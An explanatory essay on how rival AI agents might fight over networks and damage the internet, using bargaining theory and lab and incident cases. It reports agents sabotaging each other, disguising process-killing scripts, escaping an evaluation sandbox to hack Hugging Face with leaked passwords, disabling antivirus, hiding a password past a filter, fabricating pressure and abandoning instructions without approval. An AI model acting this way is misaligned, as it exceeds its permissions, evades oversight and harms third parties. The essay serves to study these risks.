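# AI Systems in Conflict: How Rival Agents Could Fight in Cyberspace and Damage the Internet

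## The scenario and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is an AI model that runs with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take many steps towards a goal on its own. An agent's operator is the person, company or state it works for. Agents do most of their work over computer networks, and as more operators run them, more agents with different goals meet on the same servers, websites and markets. Some of the newest agents are also good at breaking into computers. The worry is that several capable agents, or coalitions of agents coordinating towards a shared aim, might attack one another through these networks and damage the internet.

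No fight of this kind has yet damaged the internet, so the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, a few incidents in 2026 in which agents got out of tests and into real systems, and older kinds of malicious software. The idea of such a fight is a couple of decades older than the agents.

### How programs attack over the internet

Most break-ins start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software that allows unauthorised actions. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, often by carrying an exploit. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that someone controls together, usually without their owners noticing.

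Botnets are useful for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it. On 21 October 2016, unknown attackers used a botnet of simple internet-connected gadgets to attack Dyn, a company that, as Inverse reported, provided domain name services to Spotify, Netflix, Twitter and Reddit. The domain name system is the internet's directory, which turns the name a person types into the numerical address that computers need. The attackers did not need to attack Netflix's own servers, because browsers could no longer look up their addresses. Nature World News (2016) reported that the attack disrupted hundreds of sites for hours.

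Routing directs data across the many separate networks that make up the internet until it reaches its destination. Routing, the domain name system, cloud platforms and software repositories (public collections of code that programmers download) are all shared infrastructure, meaning services that many parties, including rivals, depend on.

These services are obvious targets, but they are sturdier than the Dyn episode suggests. MIT Technology Review's *Massive Internet Outage Could Be a Sign of Things to Come* gives one reason to think the domain name system is fairly robust, which is that it keeps copies of the same information all over the internet. Michael Vermeer studied how people might deliberately shut down the internet to stop a runaway AI, whether by manipulating routing, disrupting the domain name system or physically disconnecting key equipment, and found formidable technical and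 logistical barriers. Those barriers make a complete shutdown the least likely version of the scenario, though a fight between agents could do harm well short of that.

### The chain of claims

The scenario needs five things to be true:

1. Several capable agents or coalitions exist at once, and none is strong enough to brush the others aside.
2. Their goals conflict.
3. They attack instead of settling.
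4. The fighting spreads over shared infrastructure.
5. The damage outlasts the fight.

Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. One system might be so far ahead that it has no real rivals. Agents can have different goals that never conflict, like two assistants booking holidays for two families in different countries. Agents whose goals conflict might split the resource they both want, or stop and ask a person. A fight might stay inside one company's server. Engineers might also repair all the damage the same day, which would make it an outage. Degradation is a more serious, lasting loss of the internet's speed, reliability, openness or trustworthiness.

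A long chain of claims like this is less likely to be true than it seems. If each of the five claims has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain has about a 17% chance (0.7^5). The 70% is only an illustration, and nobody has good numbers for any of the steps.

The harm can also arise without the third claim. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which researchers asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other means of coordinating, the agents set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The service became useless without any agent needing to attack another. It therefore makes sense to define conflict between agents by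 its effects, as agents damaging, blocking or seizing what other agents use or control, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Who would be fighting

The rival agents could be agents doing ordinary work under incompatible instructions, agents run by criminals, agents run by states, or agents that no operator controls. They differ in their goals and in whether anyone can call them off.

Ordinary work is the least dramatic way for a conflict between agents to start, and the best documented. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of server software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The copies soon began sabotaging one another. One of them, considering whether to lock the rest out, weighed that against "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" is the live server). This was a small version of the scenario,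 confined to a single machine, and it was easy to remedy because the same operator ran all three agents and could have stopped them.

Criminals are hostile, but they mostly want money, and most ways of making money online need the internet to work. An expert in BBC Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* makes this point and expects targeted attacks for financial gain. Criminals have already used language models to help build botnets. *Cybercriminals unleash the world’s first AI-powered self-replicating Botnet* (Griffin, 2026) describes a campaign against servers that run Ray, a program for handling AI workloads. Researchers at the security firm Oligo found more than 230,000 such servers exposed online. In that account, the language models wrote attack code for human hackers but did not run the campaign themselves.

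A state, unlike a thief, can have a reason to break an enemy's services. The United States appears to be preparing AI for offensive work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* relays reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive AI cyber operations. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) treats military AI agents as a danger in their own right, partly because a state could lose control of them. Attribution, or working out who is behind an attack, also matters more when states are involved, because a government that gets it wrong may hit back at the wrong country.

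An agent could also have no operator. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, describes how this might happen in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An agent arranges to run on hardware outside its developer's control, either by paying for it or by going unnoticed. It then spreads by hacking more machines or finding money, and the developer can no longer switch it off.

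Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes tests in which the success rate on a whole self-replication task rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's frontier models, and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Sceptics argue that frontier models are too large to move around and need too much computing power to survive on stolen machines. Smaller models would be easier to move, and many are open-weight, which means that anyone with enough computing power can download and run them and no company can shut them down. An October 2026 study by Anthropic, which Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) summarises, found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks involved in self-replication but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. They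 did replicate across a simplified test network. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found in the study "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He has a point about the urgency, but the rate of improvement is harder to dismiss.

The agents that made headlines in 2026 mostly fall short of this. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later. The agents went beyond what OpenAI had asked for, but they had an operator throughout. However, an operator is useful only to the extent that it monitors its agents. When Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had reached real systems during security tests, a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts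 missed a case from January 2026. The company found it only after turning up more transcripts in August, so for over six months it did not know what its agents had done.

### Many systems instead of one

Most writing on AI catastrophe is about a single system. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence that could outsmart any attempt to contain it. Recent warnings still treat the threat as a single actor, even when it consists of many agents. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that a swarm might soon be able to take over the internet. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his comparison of the swarm to a "fanatically devoted collective".

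A single AI system in charge would have some reason to keep the internet working if it wanted to use it. If several systems fought, they could damage the internet even if no party wanted that, and no party could stop the damage alone. The usual remedy is to make an AI system reliably pursue its operator's aims. If this worked, it would deal with a lone system that turns on its operator. But as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, it would not stop two loyal agents from fighting when their operators' interests clash.

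The stakes are probably lower, though. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* examines the broader argument that competition between AI systems could lead to outcomes nobody wants. Its counterarguments include that such dynamics would make things worse, but not obviously enough to threaten humanity's existence, and that advanced AI might also ease them. A ruined internet would be very expensive, but people could survive it. This scenario can also lead to the other one, since a fight may end with one winner.

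### Where the idea came from

The earliest versions were hopeful. An archive of predictions at Elon University records a 1994 plan by the ecologist Thomas Ray to put simple self-replicating programs in a reserve spread across the internet, where he expected them to evolve into complex digital life. Another entry describes computer viruses and anti-virus programs as predators and prey, each driving the other to become more sophisticated. Neither entry discusses the possible effects on the network in detail.

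*Curious Yellow*, written by Brandon Wiley in the early 2000s, describes a similar conflict between computer worms. Wiley imagined a worm whose copies cooperate well enough to take over most of the internet, and concluded that the only protection would be a rival "anti-worm" that spreads security fixes by the same means. There could be any number of worms and anti-worms with different owners, and a single flaw could hand a whole protective network to the other side. Computer users would then have to stay offline, accept almost certain infection, or give control of their machines to whichever protector they distrusted least. Wiley had a small precedent in the file-sharing program Kazaa, whose company had used a rogue code update to shut users of a competing program, Morpheus, out of the network that both shared. Wiley's worms were not agents, and the contest was between the people who wrote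 their updates. But the scenario already included rivals, a shared network and harm to bystanders, about two decades before AI agents became a concern.

People usually credit Elon Musk with the AI version, on thin evidence. On 3 November 2016, after the Dyn attack, Musk tweeted that it was "only a matter of time before advanced AI is used to do this", and added that the internet was particularly susceptible to gradient descent, a method of improving a result by many small adjustments. The tweet is about people using AI to attack. Musk addressed AI fighting AI only in a reply to a follower, "good chance", which Nature World News reproduces. Inverse embellished the exchange, describing AI "showdowns in an online battlefield".

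The first well-known account centred on damage to the internet appeared in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2018* (2018). One of its ten "future shocks" was a scenario in which the danger comes from "AI weeds", low-level algorithms that slowly choke off the internet, rather than from a superintelligence. Joelle Jenny, the former diplomat who contributed the scenario, set out the steps in the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*. They are nearly the same as Ray's plan, but presented as a hazard. Programmers build general-purpose algorithms to tidy up and optimise computer systems. They give them more autonomy, then the ability to hide (so that anti-virus software leaves them alone), to copy themselves, to move between machines and to rewrite their own code. Copies that vary and multiply will evolve, and those best at grabbing memory and bandwidth will persist.

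The scenario's main strength is that no one in it means any harm. Responsibility is so dispersed that nobody clears the weeds up. Oliver Wyman's *A Tangled Web* (2018), which reprints the original entry, compares this to plastic in the ocean. If the internet became slow enough, some governments might wall off their parts of it. The scenario's weakness is its claim that intelligent algorithms are "bound to one day evolve out of control". Jenny gives little reason why people would keep granting dangerous abilities to software that was already causing trouble. The weeds also crowd each other without attacking, so the scenario describes lasting damage but not a fight.

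A 2022 essay on an online forum described the reverse, a "battle royale" among AIs with incompatible goals. In that scenario, the internet is mainly a shared weakness that people could exploit by switching it off.

Hammond and colleagues gave the subject its academic vocabulary in February 2025. They distinguish conflict from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate when people would prefer them to compete. They define conflict as any outcome, among agents whose interests partly overlap, that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. This very broad definition covers both wars and an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They list communication networks and web services among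 the common resources that competing agents might exhaust. They also describe agents hacking other agents to limit what those agents can do, but in their discussion of conflict they do not consider how the hacking would affect the networks.

*The agentic clusterfuck*, a LessWrong forum post, is probably the most exact statement of the whole idea. It starts from an open-weight agent just good enough to pay for its own computing and turn a small profit. People would then have reason to launch such agents in huge numbers, some to make money honestly, some to run scams and ransomware, and some to cause deniable trouble on behalf of states. If the hacking and the flood of activity became bad enough, the open internet might become "effectively unusable". The post gives about a 35% chance of something vaguely like this scenario in the next few years, but that estimate isn't specifically for the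 internet becoming unusable.

One reader objected that independent agents could not earn a living, because large companies would run the same models more cheaply and take the work. The reader added that crime would not support them either, since cartels and intelligence agencies have the same economies of scale. The author largely agreed, but replied that most of the incentives to cause disruption would remain. That seems right but incomplete. If the objection is correct, it mainly affects who would own the agents. Fewer would be independent, and more would work for organisations with money, which could at least in principle negotiate with each other.

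## When agents fight and when they cooperate: the observed cases

Researchers have watched capable agents both fight and cooperate, mostly in 2026. The most detailed view of a fight comes from Anthropic's experiment with three agents and one server. OpenAI's agents cooperated on a far larger scale when they attacked Hugging Face, and that attack is the most detailed view of cooperation so far.

### Three agents on one server

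Anthropic's three agents had to rewrite a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the backend ran on a fourth. The server needed only one backend, in one language, so at most one agent could follow its instructions. Anthropic tested each model in 120 four-hour runs.

The fights started when an agent noticed that something kept interfering with its work. It soon concluded, wrongly, that somebody was obstructing it on purpose, instead of considering that a colleague might have different instructions. Every model that Anthropic tested made this mistake. Once one agent had acted on it, the others were responding to real sabotage.

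The agents then protected their own code and attacked everyone else's, and their methods became more aggressive as the runs went on. They disabled one another's user accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed a rival's running programs. An agent built on Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. Another, built on the newer Opus 4.8, gave its process-killing script an innocuous name so that the others would have trouble finding and stopping it. Some agents wrote self-replicating malware or planted malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent.

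None of this needed a malicious operator, or even a careless one in the usual sense. Each instruction was harmless by itself.

### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, for instance by removing their administrator rights. It ended in passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed to stop. Runs that never settled made up the fourth kind.

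Outcomes differed greatly between models. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still going when time ran out. Runs with the more capable models, Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

That 98% is encouraging, but it only measures how the runs ended. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards, and in some runs the winner had to undo its own lockout before the truce could begin. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action sooner. If something like this happened on a shared network, any damage done before the truce would affect the network's other users.

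Agents did apologize. They left notes in files, or in the messages that accompany code changes, explaining that they had conflicting instructions. They also removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a background program).

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament, agreeing to measure how well the application performed in each language and keep the winner. In the run that Anthropic quotes, the Rust agent expected to do well and looked for measures that would favour Rust while seeming neutral, reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents handed the codebase over to the Rust agent.

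The deal was an impressive way to end the fight, but in making it the two agents abandoned their instructions without their operator's approval. That hardly matters when the operator is a researcher who wants to see what happens. A company might object, though, if its agent staked the company's project on a test designed by a competitor's agent and lost.

Anthropic suspects that the older models did so much worse because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do, and so kept escalating to carry out their instructions. The agents that made peace had usually realized that their rivals were following instructions too. This fits one standard explanation of why people fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off, which is that each side knows things about itself that the other does not.

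The set-up was contrived. Anthropic guaranteed that the agents' goals would clash, told none of them about the others and gave them enough control over the server to lock each other out. The results therefore describe what agents do once they are in such a conflict, but can't be used to estimate how often they would get into one. Anthropic reports, however, that the idea came from behaviour it had seen in real use.

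### An older case on Wikipedia

Automated programs have interfered with one another's work on a public website. Wikipedia's volunteers run bots, simple programs that correct links, undo vandalism and do other repetitive editing. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted how often these bots undid one another's edits.

Tsvetkova and colleagues counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. Over that decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted another bot 105 times, compared with 3 times for the average human. However, bots make far more edits than people do, and a smaller share of their edits are reverts. Some disputes between bots lasted years. The researchers attributed these disputes to volunteers writing their own bots with no formal way to coordinate with other bot owners.

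The finding got a lot of press, but Geiger and Halfaker (2017) refuted most of it in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. Their best example is Addbot, which removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days in March 2013. Addbot's owner had asked for and received permission to remove old links between language editions, because a new central database had made them redundant. Judged only by the number of reverts, this cleanup would be the biggest bot war in Wikipedia's history. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that real conflicts made up at most 4% of the reverts between bots, and probably about 0.5%.

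Some Wikipedia bots did come into real conflict. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references whose original links had died, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, put the missing part back. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, although their developers agreed about what the bots should do. CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed it soon after people complained. Mathbot and FrescoBot, which were programmed to format a link differently, reverted each other for two and a half years before anybody noticed.

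Incompatible instructions occur in ordinary work, but rarely, and at least on Wikipedia they did little damage. The reasons for this may not apply to agents. A Wikipedia bot needs approval for a specific task before it can edit articles, it has a known owner, and any administrator can block it. Wikipedia's rules also usually require a bot to wait ten seconds between edits. Most importantly, a Wikipedia bot whose edit is undone can only make the same edit again.

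The episode also shows why conflict between AI agents is hard to measure. An agent that overwrites another's work may be fighting it or doing routine maintenance. This ambiguity doesn't affect Anthropic's result, because disabling a colleague's account is hard to mistake for maintenance.

### Routine tasks that turn into attacks

Capable agents can do more than a Wikipedia bot, and they sometimes use those abilities against obstacles that are not rivals. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity abilities, built a simulated corporate network and gave agents three office jobs in it. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes how each job led to an attack in some runs.

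In the first case, a lead agent asked an analyst agent to find information in the company's internal wiki. The page was restricted, and the analyst reported that it had no access. The lead agent's instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!", so it sent the analyst back. In one run, it also made up the claim that "The board is FURIOUS!" The analyst read the wiki software's source code, found a flaw that let it pose as an administrator, and fetched the page.

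The second job was to download files to a backup server. When antivirus software blocked a download, the agent found an administrator's password in a local file and used it to turn the software off. In the third job, one agent wrote social media posts and another reviewed them. The reviewer objected to a post containing a password. The writer argued that management had already approved it, and the reviewer gave in. They then hid the password in the post so the company's filter would let it through.

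Irregular slightly overstates when it says that no one asked the agents to do any of this. Nobody mentioned hacking, but the people who wrote the first lead agent's instructions told it to be "ruthless" and to have its subordinates work around any obstacle. In the other two cases, a malicious user made the request and wanted malware on the server in one and a leaked password in the other. The attacks also happened only in some runs, and the backup agent was quite likely to stop when the antivirus software intervened. But Irregular is right that many developers write instructions like the first lead agent's, because they make agents finish more tasks.

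None of these agents attacked another agent, but the tests show a plausible way for a conflict to start. An agent that treats a locked page as a problem to solve may treat another agent's program the same way. Pressure from other agents can also make an agent go further than it would alone, even when they are on the same side. This happened between the lead and the analyst, when one kept rejecting the other's excuses.

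A real case may already have occurred. According to the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'*, a co-founder of Irregular described an agent at a Californian company that attacked other parts of the company's network to get more computing power, until a critical system collapsed. The company is unnamed, so the account is hard for others to check.

### Twelve hundred agents with one aim

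The agents in the OpenAI incident also ran into obstacles, but they responded by cooperating. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent had to exploit a particular vulnerability in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

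Many of the exercises were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 account for 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another. The internal model behind most of the activity rarely gave up, and it kept looking for other ways to get a passing score.

All the agents could reach one shared service, an internal repository for downloading software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent discovered that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names. It asked for help in a folder name. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents were posting messages there within a few hours. "OH MY GOD!" one reasoned on finding the messages. "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents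 had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the exercises. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised machine to administrator-level control across several of the company's computing clusters. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

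Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the work. There was too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol go through most of it. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are probably reliable, but the account of what the agents were thinking should be treated with more caution.

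### Why they cooperated

The simplest explanation is that the agents wanted the same thing and could all have it. They had worked out early on how to calculate the flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. A trick that fooled the scorer for one agent would work for the others as well, so sharing it cost nothing. Anthropic's three agents had no such luck, because a server that ran Rust could not also run TypeScript. (The OpenAI agents were wrong about the scorer, as it happens. They could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks, with no need for a conspiracy.)

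The evidence on motives gives this some support. Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. Of those, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Each agent could have several labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

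Self-interest doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own exercise. Other agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, sometimes quite pushily, and preferred those with little of their budget left. One volunteer was approved only on condition that it accept "permadeath". An agent with an unusually large budget took over much of the planning and handed out hundreds of assignments, parts of which the recipients often passed on to others.

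Training probably contributed. About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. OpenAI later found in the training records that the model had occasionally improvised channels for talking to other agents, and that the training had rewarded this.

Agents built on the same model also tend to have the same ideas, which makes it easy for them to guess what each other will do. Two agents on the board independently invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 out of 30 agents chose the same name for their copy of a shared project.

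Identical copies of an agent can still fight, as the agents in the backend conflict did. Anthropic has results showing both cooperation and conflict. In a pricing game, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched one another's prices exactly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time and all lost out.

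The most important difference between the backend fight and the message board seems to be whether the agents' goals were compatible, but there were others. OpenAI's agents met through messages asking for help, while Anthropic's met when their work started breaking. The models also came from different companies and had different training. To isolate the effect of goals, researchers would have to run the same model with the same means of communication and change only the goals.

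The missing safeguards are another reason for caution. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them without the instructions that its customers' agents receive. In its follow-up tests, restoring the normal ChatGPT set-up could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure, which suggests that ordinary users' agents would seldom behave like this. Attackers, however, would have no reason to leave the safeguards on. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Michael Dalton expects attackers to build such groups of agents deliberately.

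### Rules and quarrels on the message board

Hundreds of agents were using the same files and stolen passwords, and they soon got in one another's way, so they made rules. A shared resource could have an owner. An agent could post HOLD to ask the others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a plan another agent had announced.

Sometimes this worked well. One team kept an important file in a shared store, and only the file's owner was supposed to change it. When the file vanished and the owner stopped answering, a teammate with a spare copy hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy only after nobody vetoed the plan. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

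A veto could even restrain the group. One agent had found a way to send email from a hacked account and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the board first. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. The objection was odd, since the agents were already breaking into a company.

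At other times the rules failed. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and none did so in time. Another noted that many of its peers were ignoring a hold and had probably overwhelmed a queue. A third found that someone had overwritten its code repository despite its HOLD, so its next job would run the wrong program. It suspected either recklessness or malice, and decided to restore the code and post a veto. The backend fights had begun with much the same suspicion, but this agent had somewhere to complain.

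Anyone could also post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Each published a public key, a number that others could use to check its signatures, and kept secret the matching private key needed to make them. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages.

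The scheme could prove that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent was who it had first claimed to be. At least one agent also ran a script because the message looked signed, without checking the signature. Still, without being asked, these agents had built a working authentication system within hours of needing one.

The agents deferred completely to the group, which is worrying for the scenario of rival AI systems. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One explained why it carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so. Good cooperation within a coalition of agents does not protect anyone outside it, and may well make the coalition a more dangerous opponent.

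### Overloading a shared service

Agents had already knocked out the repository before any of this. They had been leaving notes for one another in it since May, and in late June some of them obtained administrator rights. On 27 June a security tool flagged related activity. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The traffic continued until the repository became unavailable late on 4 July.

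OpenAI took the damaged repository offline and had a rebuilt one running early on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the agents' notes. According to Axios, the agents found another way to communicate within two days.

Agents had broken into the repository, but OpenAI attributes the outage to the volume of their activity. The agents needed the service they were disrupting. The flooded job queue in Anthropic's laboratory failed for a similar reason.

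Anthropic blames the queue's collapse partly on how similar the agents were. When a service slows down, some people complain, some stop using it for a while and a few keep retrying. Copies of one model are likely to make the same choice at the same time, and if they all retry, they put the worst possible load on the service. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents can agree on rules might help, although that depends on their instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate. OpenAI's agents had such a forum, but it ran on the same service they overloaded.

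The damage was modest because only OpenAI's own research depended on the private repository, and engineers replaced it in little more than a day. By the definitions used here, this was an outage and not degradation. A public repository serves many more people and could presumably absorb much more traffic. This is still the clearest case so far of agents taking down real shared infrastructure.

### Agents from different developers

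In both big cases, every agent came from a single developer, and a single organisation could switch them all off. The scenario concerns rivals with different makers and operators. Anthropic expects outside agents to behave less uniformly than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. That should make sudden mass failures like the flooded queue less likely. It might also make truces harder to reach, because an agent may not be able to predict how a different model will respond to a peace offer as well as a Mythos 5 agent can predict the response of its own copy.

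There is a little evidence on how agents from different developers treat each other. Andon Labs, which runs a simulated vending-machine business as a test for AI models, set Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Claude finished with the most money. It also broke 11 truces, more than its two rivals combined, according to Cohesity's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Opus 5 is a different model from Mythos 5, and an agent in a business game can profit from breaking a truce, which the backend agents mostly could not. An agent that expects a rival to break a truce has less reason to accept one.

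## Why rivals might fight when a settlement would cost less

Fighting uses up computing power, reveals exploits and breaks things that both sides may want afterwards. Two agents that want the same machines could in principle work out who would probably win, divide the machines accordingly and skip the fight. Anyone who expects capable agents to attack one another has to explain why they wouldn't settle instead.

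Political scientists face the same puzzle about wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed that two rational sides should nearly always have some settlement that both prefer to fighting, and asked what could stop them from reaching it. Much of the writing on conflict between AI systems starts from Fearon's model, which is simple enough to work through with numbers.

### The bargaining range

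Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a pool of computing power. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses cA from the fighting itself and B loses cB. On average, A gets p − cA from a fight and B gets 1 − p − cB. A therefore prefers any deal that gives it more than p − cA to fighting, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + cB. The shares for A between those two numbers make up the bargaining range, where both sides prefer settling to fighting.

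With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, a fight gives A 0.5 and B 0.3 on average, and the remaining 0.2 is lost. Both do better than fighting under any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of that range equals the sum of the two costs, so higher costs leave more room for a deal. If A is stronger, it can demand a bigger share, but its strength doesn't by itself make a fight more likely.

The result assumes that the prize can be divided. Computing power, bandwidth and money are easy to divide, but the server in Anthropic's experiment was not. Fearon points out that rivals can usually get around this by paying each other, taking turns or drawing lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize can't be divided. But a rival that draws the losing lot may decide to fight after all, as Clifton notes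 in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities).

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational rivals might fight. They may have private information and a reason to lie about it, or they may have a commitment problem, meaning they can see a good deal but can't trust each other to keep it.

### When both sides are confident

Suppose A thinks it would win a fight with probability 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.5. Each expects to lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, whoever wins. A therefore expects to get 0.7 by fighting and demands at least that much. B expects to get 0.4, so it offers A at most 0.6, and no split satisfies both.

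This happens whenever the two estimates differ by more than what the two sides would together lose by fighting. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the combined loss is 0.2. Rivals can settle without agreeing exactly about who is stronger. If A had put its chance of winning at 0.65, any share for A between 0.55 and 0.6 would have satisfied both sides.

Sharing private information should bring the rivals' estimates closer together, but Fearon argues that each side gets a better deal by looking stronger than it is. If B can announce its strength without giving anything up, it will announce whatever gets it the best offer, and A will learn nothing. AI agents have the same incentive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent competing for a shared resource can misreport how urgently it needs that resource, and that an agent may build up trust over time and then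 break it when the stakes are highest.

Sometimes a side can prove its strength only by revealing information that would weaken it. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, and most historians think it would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining the plan would have helped Russia counter it.

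This problem is probably worse in cyberspace. A country can parade its tanks without losing them, but an agent that proves it can break into a rival's servers by showing how also reveals what the rival needs to fix. Once the rival fixes the flaw, the exploit is of little use against it. Even if the agent keeps its method secret, a demonstration gives the rival reason to start looking for the flaw. Agents therefore have good reason to hide the abilities that both sides would need to know about to judge who is likely to win.

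In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein gives more reasons to expect bad estimates. The paper is about war between AIs and people, but some of its reasons also apply to rival AIs. AI abilities are hard to measure, test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, and there are no past wars of this kind to learn from. Goldstein also expects AIs and people to disagree because they analyse evidence differently. That should matter more between agents from different developers than between two agents built on the same model.

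### When striking first pays

Rivals can agree about everything and still fight. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the deal, neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate later.

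Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. Striking first therefore gives A an expected 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, while it gives B 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. Each needs at least that much to stay peaceful, which adds up to 1.1, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

A deal that gave A 0.6 would be better for both sides than a fight with the original odds. But A could get 0.65 by breaking the deal and striking first, and B could get 0.45 instead of 0.4 by doing the same. In general, no deal holds when the advantage of striking first (here 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.3) is bigger than the combined cost of fighting (here 0.2).

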